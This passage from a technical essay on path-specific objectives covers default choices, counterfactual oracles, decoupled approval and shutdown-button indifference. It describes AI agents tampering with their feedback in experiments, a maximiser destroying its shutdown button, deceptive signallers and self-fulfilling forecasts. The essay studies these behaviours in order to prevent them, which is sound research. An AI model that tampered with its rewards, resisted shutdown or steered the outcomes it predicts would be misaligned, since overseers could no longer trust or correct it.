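Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with an agent that can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent values both careers equally until it asks a parent, and it adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the answer she would give determines its reward function.

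When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask and went straight to the money, which was worth 4.9 by its mixed reward function but −0.1 to a doctor. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

In another test, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The ordinary agent asked the father, who stood nearer. Armstrong and colleagues give this agent a true value of 2.45 and the counterfactual agent 5.0. This comparison is less convincing, since the mother's answer counts as correct only because the default policy visits her. If that policy had visited the father, the ordinary agent's behaviour would have been correct and worth 5.2.

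Doing nothing would have been a bad default here. If the agent asks neither parent, its reward function remains an equal mix of the two careers, so a counterfactual agent with that default would also pursue money when both parents would have said "doctor". Saying nothing is a natural default for a forecaster, but a system that has to learn what people want needs a default policy that gathers that information.

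Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that counterfactual reward may also leave the system with an incentive to learn what its reward function would have been. This incentive is often useful, but it could lead the system to interrogate the user forcefully.

### Decoupled approval

The defaults so far are fixed in advance or taken from the present state. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes its default from the system's current policy. In the paper's setting, a supervisor rates individual actions, taking long-term consequences into account, and the system maximises only the current rating. The system's actions can disturb the mechanism that delivers the ratings.

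At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, a, and learns from the supervisor's rating of the other, k. If a disturbs the rating mechanism and inflates the rating, the credit goes to k, which did not cause the inflation. In terms of path-specific objectives, a is the default action, and k is scored as though the mechanism were in the state that a produces.

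Let δ(s, k) be the true rating in state s, and suppose that tampering adds the same amount c to the rating of any query. A policy-gradient method makes each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to its reward, and its expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

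The last factor is always zero, so on average the tampering has no effect on what the system learns. The second term splits into a product only because c depends on a, which is independent of k. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so the system learns to favour actions that increase c.

This default changes as the policy changes, so the standard convergence results don't apply directly. Uesato and colleagues prove that a version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the right ranking of actions. Their version needs a correction for how often the policy queries each action, and they give a case in which, without that correction, it converges to tampering.

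The experiments used a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
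| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall from 78% comes from maximising immediate approval. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The figures are averages of only two training runs per method, and the "supervisor" was a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would find the job harder, because they would have to imagine the results of actions that nobody performs.

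This argument depends on the assumption that tampering raises all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of queries about themselves. In an invented example, the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 5 to the rating of any query about tampering. If the policy tampers on a fraction x of steps, such a query gets an average rating of 5x. When x is above 0.2, that is higher than the rating for honest work, so training pushes the policy towards more tampering, and when x is below 0.2, training pushes it towards less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still helps if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

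### A default that matches the system's own behaviour

Taylor and Olah had already proposed taking the default from the system's own behaviour in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In their formula $v_d(d')$, d serves as the default and d′ is the distribution under evaluation. They call d optimal if

$$d \in \arg\max_{d'}\, v_d(d').$$

So the default is what the system actually does, and given that default the system has nothing better to do.

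Such a d always exists when the number of actions is finite. For each default d, consider its best responses, the distributions that score best against it. Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and the map from d to its set of best responses has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some d is a best response to itself. The same theorem can be used to prove that finite games have Nash equilibria.

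The solution can be strange. In Taylor and Olah's own example, an AI has four actions, and its utility depends on whether its shutdown button ends up pressed.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

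An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, no single action is optimal. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would have been better given that. If it makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and shutting down would have been better given that. The other two actions fail in the same way. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips half the time. The button then has a 50% chance of being pressed, and both actions score 5.

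As intended, the AI no longer presses or destroys the button for its own ends. But its real utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips only when the button is pressed and they add no utility. When the button is unpressed, it shuts down and makes none. The score of 5 comes entirely from combinations that never occur, such as paperclips with an unpressed button.

Decoupled approval avoids this because it assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query. Tampering therefore doesn't change which action is best, whereas the shutdown button does.

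Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* instead keeps the default separate from the AI's behaviour. The AI optimises one distribution over actions, while a second distribution, which nobody optimises, determines the channel. This removes the need for a fixed point, but the AI's behaviour now depends on the second distribution. If that distribution always selects shutdown, the button is unpressed in the calculation, so the AI makes 10 paperclips. If it always selects making paperclips, the AI shuts down.

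Taylor replied that a preset distribution doesn't reflect what the AI actually does. If random actions would never lead people to press the button, an AI with random actions as its default assigns no probability to a press and puts no effort into checking. A similar choice arises in the indifference methods that Carey and Everitt compare in *Human Control*. Utility indifference sets the human's instruction to a single value, while causal indifference gives each value some probability, so only causal indifference gives the system a reason to prepare for both.

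The coin-flip objection to Taylor's policy version, in which the system ignores a coin that determines the button, also matters for shutdown. An AI that sees its operators reaching for the button ought to start winding down safely. If its default uses only the overall probability of a press, it ignores what it sees. Farquhar and colleagues' baselines avoid this by starting from the present state, in which the operators are already reaching for the button. The discussion under Armstrong's note includes a similar fix, in which the AI takes account of everything up to now except the action it is considering. One reply warns that because such an AI treats the button as independent of its actions, it may prefer to rewrite itself to keep using today's probability of a press rather than revise it later.

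A later comment under the same note shows what goes wrong if the AI conditions on the button's state instead of intervening on it. Suppose the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. Given that the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the plan looks excellent. Under the intervention do(B = unpressed), the button's state gives no evidence about the draw, so the ticket has its usual expected value.

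### Resetting the default to the latest forecast

A default that follows the system's own behaviour can also arise by accident. Suppose the predictor covers a series of identical banks, one after another. For the first bank the default is to publish nothing, and the forecast is 0.1. The designer then decides that the latest published forecast is a more realistic default, since that is what depositors are used to seeing. Each forecast now follows from the one before:

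$$p_{n+1} = 0.1 + 0.85\,p_n.$$

The second forecast is 0.185 and the third is 0.257. After ten resets the forecast is about 0.56, and after twenty it is about 0.64. The distance to 2/3 shrinks by 15% with each reset, so the forecasts converge to 2/3. That is also Taylor and Olah's solution, because the best forecast is 2/3 when the default is 2/3.

The forecasts are in a sense better, because the forecast of 2/3 matches the failure rate after publication and the predictor is therefore well calibrated. But two thirds of the banks now fail, compared with 18.5% when the default was silence. Although the predictor had no incentive to influence the outcome for any single bank, depositors' reactions to each forecast entered the next bank's calculation through the default.

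The incentive also comes back if the predictor plans ahead. A predictor that always gives the best forecast for the current default has path-specific losses that total about 1.37 over the first seven banks. One that always forecasts certain failure loses 0.90 on the first bank. Its default is then certain failure, so the bank in the calculation fails 95% of the time and the predictor loses only 0.05 on each of the other six, for a total of 1.20. Each forecast now affects the next score through the next default, which is the kind of indirect dependence that the condition on $\bar z$ rules out. If silence is the default for every bank, no forecast affects any later calculation.

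## Which paths may be cut

The default output determines the values that the cut-off variables take in the calculation. The designer also has to choose which variables to cut off and find every path along which the output could affect them.

### Which arrows to remove

In a slightly more detailed diagram of the bank, the forecast reaches the score along two paths:

$$\text{forecast} \to \text{withdrawals} \to \text{bank's fate} \to \text{score}, \qquad \text{forecast} \to \text{score}.$$

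Cutting any one arrow on the longer path produces the same objective. If the designer cuts the arrow from forecast to withdrawals, depositors in the calculation behave as if they had read nothing, and their behavior determines the bank's fate. If the designer cuts the last arrow instead, depositors in the calculation react to the forecast, but the score still uses the fate the bank would have had under the default.

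The direct arrow has to stay. Suppose a designer cuts it, leaves the longer path open and uses a default forecast of 0.1. The calculation then compares 0.1 with what actually happens to the bank, whatever number the predictor publishes. If the bank fails with probability q, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.8q. The predictor can lower this only by lowering q, so it publishes 0, the forecast that causes the fewest withdrawals. It does this for weak and strong banks alike, because the objective now rewards only influence. Cutting both paths also fails, because every forecast then gets the same score.

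*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes this last problem in a small game. One player sees a number and sends a signal, and a second player sees the signal and bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. To prevent deception, Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the signal to the bet. The signaller could affect its utility only through that arrow, so it learned nothing.

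The method worked in the other game, where the signaller is either strong or weak and chooses whether to defend or retreat. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. The opponent attacks only those who retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 points for bluffing by defending and 1 for retreating. With the path through the opponent's decision cut, the signaller optimises only for the 1 point for the suitable action, so a weak signaller retreats. Both are one-step games against an opponent with a fixed policy, but the difference between them reflects a general requirement that a path-specific objective leave some permitted path along which the system can do useful work. A predictor has such a path in the direct arrow from forecast to score.

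There are more paths to find when a system acts repeatedly. With A for actions, S for the robust state and Z for the delicate state, the current action can influence the delicate state two steps later in several ways, including these:

$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to Z_2, \qquad A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2, \qquad A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to Z_2.$$

The path through $A_1$ exists because the system's next action responds to the state that its current action produced. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state, which closes all three paths. They keep the arrows out of the delicate state, so the system can still adapt to a user's tastes.

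A designer can also choose which paths to cut by time instead of by variable. *MONA* does this by removing the paths to later rewards. The system keeps a control incentive on the current state and the overseer's current approval, so an action that immediately misleads the overseer can still be rewarded.

All of this assumes that the designer knows which paths exist. Suppose the designer scores forecasts against real outcomes after correcting for the withdrawals each forecast caused, but doesn't know that other banks also read the forecasts and stop lending to any bank with a bad one. That path is missing from the diagram, so it isn't cut. The corrected outcomes still include the effect of the lost loans, and the predictor can gain by discouraging lenders. Using only simulated outcomes would prevent this particular problem, because a simulation without lenders can't reward the predictor for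 influencing them, but the forecasts would then be only as accurate as the simulation.

### What makes a variable delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, and they give five reasons why it might be.

| Reason | Why it is hard to specify a reward | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not ordered | No ethical ranking of the values exists, or writing one down would be unethical. | A user's political views |
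| Vague | A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. | How well informed a reader is |
| Unenforceable | The designers can state the reward, but the system could disable it. | The hardware that implements the reward function |
| Illegal | The law forbids rewarding a system for influencing the variable. | The market price of an asset |
| Structural | The designers want the system to leave the variable to someone else. | A performance measure that another system relies on |

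Leaving the variable out of the reward function doesn't help in any of these cases. A recommender rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing people's political views if those views affect what they click on.

Most of the reasons in this table don't fit the bank's fate well, because nearly everyone agrees that a bank's survival is better than its failure, and a designer could easily write a reward for it. The structural reason is the one that applies. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Similarly, people want a forecaster to report on banks and leave decisions about them to others.

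A variable is manipulable if deliberate action can easily do harm through it. Stability is a separate condition, because removing an incentive stops only deliberate influence. A stable variable withstands undirected influence too. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable. The right pressure in the right places opens it, but fumbling with it at random, or even using it as a mallet, may not.

Farquhar and colleagues also compare the two conditions to safety and security in computing. Requiring users to type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for variables that resist accidents but not attacks.

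A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. For any manipulable variable, there is some behaviour that can harm it, so the designer has to judge how likely a system is to behave that way without an incentive to influence the variable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for a reward function's implementation, which designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The bank is much less stable, since even the path-specific forecast makes it more likely to fail.

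### A forecast with two kinds of reader

Suppose a regulator also reads the bank forecasts. It rescues any bank with a forecast between 20% and 80%, leaves safer banks alone and gives up on those above 80%. A rescue divides the chance of failure by five. Depositors react as before, so a forecast of p gives the bank a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.85p without a rescue. If the predictor publishes nothing, which is the default, nobody reacts and the bank has a 10% chance of failing.

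| Paths cut | Best forecast | Chance of failure in the calculation | Actual chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depositors' and regulator's | 10% | 10% | 18.5% |
| Depositors' only | 20% | 2% | 5.4% |
| Neither | 100% | 95% | 95% |

With both paths cut, the predictor estimates how likely the bank is to fail if neither the depositors nor the regulator sees the forecast. The predictor has no incentive to influence withdrawals, the rescue or the bank.

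A designer might cut only the depositors' path, hoping to learn how likely the bank is to fail after the regulator responds but without a panic. A forecast of 10% would be accurate, because it is too low to trigger a rescue and the bank in the calculation then fails 10% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.09. But a forecast of 20% triggers a rescue, which lowers the chance of failure in the calculation to 2% and the expected loss to 0.052. The predictor therefore forecasts 20%, even though the bank's risk is 10% without a rescue and 2% with one. It still has an incentive to influence the outcome because the path from the forecast through the regulator to the bank and the score remains open.

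The bank benefits from this, failing less often than in the other two cases. But because the forecast was false, the regulator has spent money on a bank that it would have left alone under its own rule.

With neither path cut, the forecast describes what actually happens after publication, and the predictor has an incentive to influence the outcome through both groups of readers. The penalty for a false alarm of 20% is now 0.072, because depositors withdraw money too. The penalty for forecasting certain failure is only 0.05, since the regulator gives up and the depositors run.

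Some predictions are supposed to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence what they predict, gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. With its path cut, the regulator can still read the forecast and step in, because the cut affects only the score. To decide whether a rescue is worthwhile, the regulator needs to know how likely failure is without one, which is what the predictor estimates when both paths are cut. Someone deciding whether to lend to the bank has a better reason to want the regulator's path open, because a lender cares about the risk after any rescue.

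For some banks, though, no single number can give the lender that information. Suppose a bank's risk without a forecast is 30%, and the depositors' path is still cut. Any forecast from 20% to 80% brings a rescue and lowers the risk to 6%, while any other forecast leaves it at 30%, so whatever the predictor publishes is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the same problem with Covid. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing keeps infections low. Infections therefore stay low after a high forecast and spread after a low one, so both forecasts are wrong.

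The proposed remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action the policy makers might take. For this bank, the predictor would report 30% without a rescue and 6% with one. The paper calls such a target forecast-invariant, meaning that the forecast does not change the probabilities it describes. This works for the bank only if the depositors' path is cut, because withdrawals prompted by the forecast would change both probabilities.

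Scoring these conditional forecasts can bring the incentive back. In the example of the bank with a 10% risk, suppose the regulator acts on the no-rescue forecast, but the score counts only the forecast for the action the regulator takes. A predictor can then get the bank rescued by reporting 20% without a rescue and 2% with one. The false 20% is never scored, and the expected loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. The forecast still affects the score through the regulator's choice, so the designer has to deal with that path too.

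### Who draws the line

Whether a predictor may steer a regulator is partly an ethical question, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated moral choice. In their simulated recommender system, they treated users' tastes as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Someone worried about compulsive use might have classed both as delicate.

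Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that choices like these hide value judgements inside a technical design. They ask how to separate the aspects of a person that a system may influence from those it may not. Choosing the default also hides a value judgement. To estimate how a user's views would have developed without the recommender, a designer has to decide what would replace it: random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Some of these might leave the user more polarised than others.

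Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would make some systems useless, as Carroll and colleagues point out, though it would avoid having to decide which influence is manipulative. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students know, and a user might ask a recommender for that kind of influence.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that without a path-specific objective, the designer would have to specify which user preferences are desirable, and that deciding which variables to leave alone requires much less. That seems right, although choosing a default brings back part of the question of which preferences are desirable. A designer who picks random posts as the baseline also picks which changes in a user's views count as natural.

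Another objection is that real systems don't come divided into variables. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, an early version of the idea, Taylor warned that the channel would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that it is often unclear how to divide up reality. One example is the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences. If a designer puts both into one node, cutting the paths to that node removes any reward for informing the user along with any reward for changing their tastes. If the designer separates them, a single news report may still change both. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may represent the world in categories unlike ours, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence a person even when that is the result.

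Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow directly from how the designers built the system and its objective. This is a good answer for the arrows into the reward, which the designers specified, but a much weaker one for what happens in a reader's mind. The bank is an intermediate case, because depositors and the regulator are separate groups whose reactions economists can study, but a rescue also affects whether depositors panic.

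Even a well-chosen variable has to be at least partly observable, and beliefs and tastes are hard to observe. Farquhar and colleagues see some progress in work that became Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. That paper used records of past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences change, and tested the model in simulations.

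### Changes that people endorse

Some critics think no causal diagram, however well drawn, could settle which influence is acceptable. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) name path-specific objectives among the proposals they find unsatisfactory, because people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that helped the second person enjoy mushrooms would be making a change that person welcomes. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," Ashton and Franklin write, because the same arrow can represent both welcome and unwelcome changes.

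Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that this would not end manipulation, since a recommender could first change what users want to want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes a related argument with a formal example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system showed them to him, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Most people would trust Bob's original preferences over his later ones. If the system instead introduced Bob to an unfamiliar kind of music, the states, actions and rewards could be exactly the same, but many people would trust his later preferences. The mathematical structure may therefore not be enough to identify the right objective.

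They also argue that judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it can still lead to harm. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would keep longing for it. An assistant judged by that unchanged ambition would push him into poetry and make him miserable. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, this assistant has no incentive to change Derek's preferences, because changing them does not raise its score. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive to change preferences whenever every optimal policy changes how they would have developed.

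Ward and colleagues, two of whom helped propose path-specific objectives, base their reply on a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. Under this definition, a system that isn't trying to change a user's preferences isn't manipulating the user, whether or not the user would endorse any changes that result. This answers the objection that manipulation can't be defined without knowing what people endorse, at least for those who accept the definition. The system doesn't try to stop the user from developing new interests, but it also doesn't help someone who wants to be taught to like mushrooms, because it has no more incentive to cause a welcome change than an unwelcome one.

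Researchers still disagree about how to define manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, and notes that the line between this and manipulation is contentious. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This definition is hard to express as a rule about paths, because a sound argument and a trick can both lead from the system's output to the same belief. A designer could cut one and keep the other only by giving the person's reasoning its own node.

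Carroll and colleagues propose permitting influence when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would allow a tutor to teach when the student would approve under any preferences they might develop, which a blanket cut would not allow. But the test can be so restrictive that only doing nothing passes, as in Bob's case.

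Endorsement matters less for a bank forecaster than for a recommender or a tutor. Depositors who withdraw their money after reading a forecast may endorse their decision, and may be right to make it on the evidence they have. The path through their decision is still worth cutting, because a predictor that gains from withdrawals can gain by publishing a false forecast.

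## When the objective can be estimated

Once designers have chosen a default and cut the unwanted paths, a path-specific objective has an exact value in any fully specified causal model. Designers rarely have such a model, and experiments can't always replace one. The objective combines what happens after the system's output with what would have happened to the same person, under the same chance factors, after the default output. Only one of these happens to each person. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, point out that no experiment can both treat and not treat the same patient. Trying one after the other doesn't help, because the first trial can change the patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, note that a patient who takes a drug and then an antidote may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial is in effect a trial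 on someone new.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a recommender can send new users a reminder, and the default is to send nothing. Some users become daily users (the robust state), and daily use narrows their tastes (the delicate state). A daily user with narrow tastes clicks on an advert worth 1. The reminder carries an advert worth 0.2. In a randomised trial, one third of users become daily users without the reminder and two thirds with it.

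At least two models fit this result. In both, users fall into three equally large groups that nobody can tell apart in advance.

| Group | Without reminder | With reminder, model A | With reminder, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Daily | Not daily | Daily |
| 2 | Not daily | Daily | Daily |
| 3 | Not daily | Daily | Not daily |

In model A the reminder annoys some users so much that they stay away, while in model B it never puts anyone off.

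If the objective cuts the arrow from daily use to tastes, a reminder gets credit for a click only if the user visits daily after the reminder and would also have visited daily without it. Only users who would have visited daily anyway have narrow tastes under the default. Model A has no users who meet both conditions, and in model B they are a third of users. The reminder therefore scores 0.2 in model A and 0.53 in model B. Sending nothing scores 0.33 in both, so the best action depends on which model is right. But every experiment gives the same results in both models, even if it forces people to visit daily or somehow sets their tastes directly.

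A quantity is identifiable from experiments if any two models that have the same graph and give the same results in every experiment also give it the same value. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses a pair of models with these same proportions to prove that some path-specific effects are not identifiable.

### The recanting witness

The trouble in this example comes from daily use, which affects clicks both directly and through tastes. Avin and colleagues show that this pattern is the general cause. A path-specific effect of X on Y is not identifiable if there is a variable W for which all of these hold:

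- X affects W along a permitted path.
- W affects Y along a permitted path.
- W also affects Y along a cut path.

W is called a recanting witness because it responds inconsistently to X. Along the permitted path it behaves as if X had its actual value, and along the cut path as if X had its reference value. Computing the effect requires knowing how often each pair of W's values occurs together in the same person, but experiments measure only how often each value occurs on its own.

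Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The researcher can't learn this from experiments, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments are enough for the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so there is no witness.

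In the diagram that Farquhar and colleagues use for a system that acts repeatedly, the robust state after the first action, $S_1$, is a recanting witness:

$$A_0 \to S_1 \to \text{reward} \;\;(\text{permitted}), \qquad A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to \text{reward} \;\;(\text{cut}).$$

The next delicate state, $Z_1$, isn't a recanting witness, because the cut gives it its default value along every path. But any system whose actions have lasting effects on the robust state is likely to face the problem, which is also common outside AI. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) says that recanting witnesses often invalidate standard analyses of complex real-world systems.

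Farquhar and colleagues' paper states the criterion backwards, saying that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* witness. Avin and colleagues prove in two theorems that a witness makes the effect unidentifiable, and that without one the effect is identifiable as long as the chance factors of different variables are independent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also gives the criterion as Avin and colleagues do. The mistake seems to be only in the wording, since Farquhar and colleagues then give $S_1$ as an example of a variable that makes the effect unidentifiable.

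### Why a single forecast escapes

For a predictor that gives one forecast p, with every path through the world cut, the expected objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(p, Y_{\bar p})\big] = \sum_y P(Y_{\bar p} = y)\, S(p, y).$$

The designer wrote the scoring rule S, so the only unknown is how likely each outcome is under the default. If the default is silence, the designer can estimate this by withholding the forecast in randomly chosen cases and observing the outcomes. In the bank example, about 10% of the banks with withheld forecasts fail. The designer can use that rate to compute the expected loss of any forecast, including forecasts the predictor never made.

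Under the criterion, neither withdrawals nor the bank's fate is a witness, because both affect the score only along the cut path. There can be a witness if the designer leaves another path open. Suppose that path runs through a regulator who reads the forecast and rescues the bank, which also calms depositors. If the designer holds withdrawals at their level under silence, the rescue becomes a witness, because it helps the bank directly along a permitted path and through calmer depositors along a cut one. If the designer cuts only the arrow from the forecast to withdrawals and lets depositors respond to the rescue, there is no witness, and the experiment is to send the forecast to the regulator in confidence.

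### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle (2017) makes the withholding experiment part of normal operation. After someone submits a question, a biased coin decides between two modes. Everitt and colleagues describe them using the question-answering diagram:

| Mode | Who sees the answer | Reward | What the mode cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read mode | People | Always 0 | The arrows into the reward |
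| Reward mode | Only an automated scorer | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | The arrow from answer to world state |

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, write E for the event that the answer stays hidden, $I_E$ for a variable that is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, F for the quantity in question and o for the answer. The reward is $I_E\,S(F, o)$, and its expected value is

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,o) \mid E\big].$$

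Since the coin doesn't depend on the answer, P(E) is constant and doesn't affect which answer is best. With a proper scoring rule, which an honest estimate maximises, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This is the path-specific objective with silence as the default, and the oracle optimises it using real outcomes, without simulation. The design doesn't need a reward function either. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence.

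Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's squared error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, where the paper's formula gives an average of about 19 for a network that has learned the hidden profits perfectly. The experiment confirms that training on hidden answers produces the intended forecast, but the task is too simple to test whether a capable system would find another way to influence its score.

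Scoring only the hidden forecasts leaves few scored examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that the probability of hiding an answer is small. If it is 1%, a predictor that covers 10,000 banks gets 100 scored forecasts, and only about ten of those banks fail. An estimate of the failure rate from 100 banks is typically off by about three percentage points, compared with 0.3 from all 10,000. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves more users without a forecast. To get more scored examples, the designer can put many questions into each hidden round, including ones whose answers nobody needs.

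Hidden answers to some questions are also hard to score. To score a hidden answer to "will this medical treatment work?", someone has to give the treatment without having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit the oracle to questions whose outcome an automated system can check when the answer stays hidden.

They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same problem can arise between competitors. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles on the same banks, each with its own 1% coin, and depositors react to one forecast as they would to two matching ones. In 99% of the cases that train one oracle, depositors have read the other's forecast. If the other forecasts p, the best forecast is then 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.99p,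 and if both keep learning, they converge to about 0.63 instead of 0.1. Neither oracle has an incentive to influence the banks, but each trains on outcomes that the other's forecast has influenced. Sharing one coin would solve this, because both forecasts would be hidden in the same cases.

### One copy for the scorer and one for the readers

Withholding a forecast sends different things to different recipients, since the scorer gets the forecast and the depositors get silence. We can write these as two variables, $p_{\text{score}}$ and $p_{\text{read}}$, which ordinary publication sets to the same value. The objective becomes

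$$\mathbb{E}\big[S \mid do(p_{\text{score}} = p,\; p_{\text{read}} = \bar p)\big].$$

This is an ordinary intervention on two variables, so it doesn't require knowing what would have happened to the same bank in another world. Statisticians who study mediation call this the interventionist approach. For Pearl's drug that causes headaches, they would treat the drug as two ingredients, one that acts on the disease and one that causes the headache, and ask what happens to patients who take only the first. Someone could make that pill and test it. But the approach assumes that each ingredient works only along its own path. For a predictor, this means the scorer's copy must not leak to the readers.

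Raghavan and Bareinboim apply a similar idea to an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors want to know whether the system penalises certain car colours. A car's colour may also affect its speed, for example because other drivers react differently to a red car. In their example, even a trial that assigns drivers cars at random can't isolate the direct effect of colour on the ticket. But the auditors can edit the colour in the footage. If they change a blue car to red, the system processes footage of a red car, although everyone around the car reacted to a blue one.

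Splitting the output doesn't help when there is a recanting witness. In the reminder example, the objective requires two values of daily use for the same user, and two copies of the reminder still produce only one value. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the cause, the arrows that splitting the output can control. Raghavan and Bareinboim consider an experimenter who can change the value of any variable separately for each variable it affects. Even this experimenter can't directly sample a quantity that requires the same variable under two different conditions.

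### Extra assumptions for several steps

When there is a witness, the designer has to add assumptions that experiments can't check. For the reminder, the missing number is the share of users who would visit daily both with and without it.

| Assumption | Share who visit daily either way | Reminder's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reminder never puts anyone off | 1/3 | 0.53 |
| The two responses are independent | 2/9 | 0.42 |
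| None | Between 0 and 1/3 | Between 0.20 and 0.53 |

The assumption in the first row is called monotonicity, which Shpitser and Pearl mention as one that can make such quantities identifiable. It seems plausible for a friendly reminder but much less so for political content, which attracts some people and repels others.

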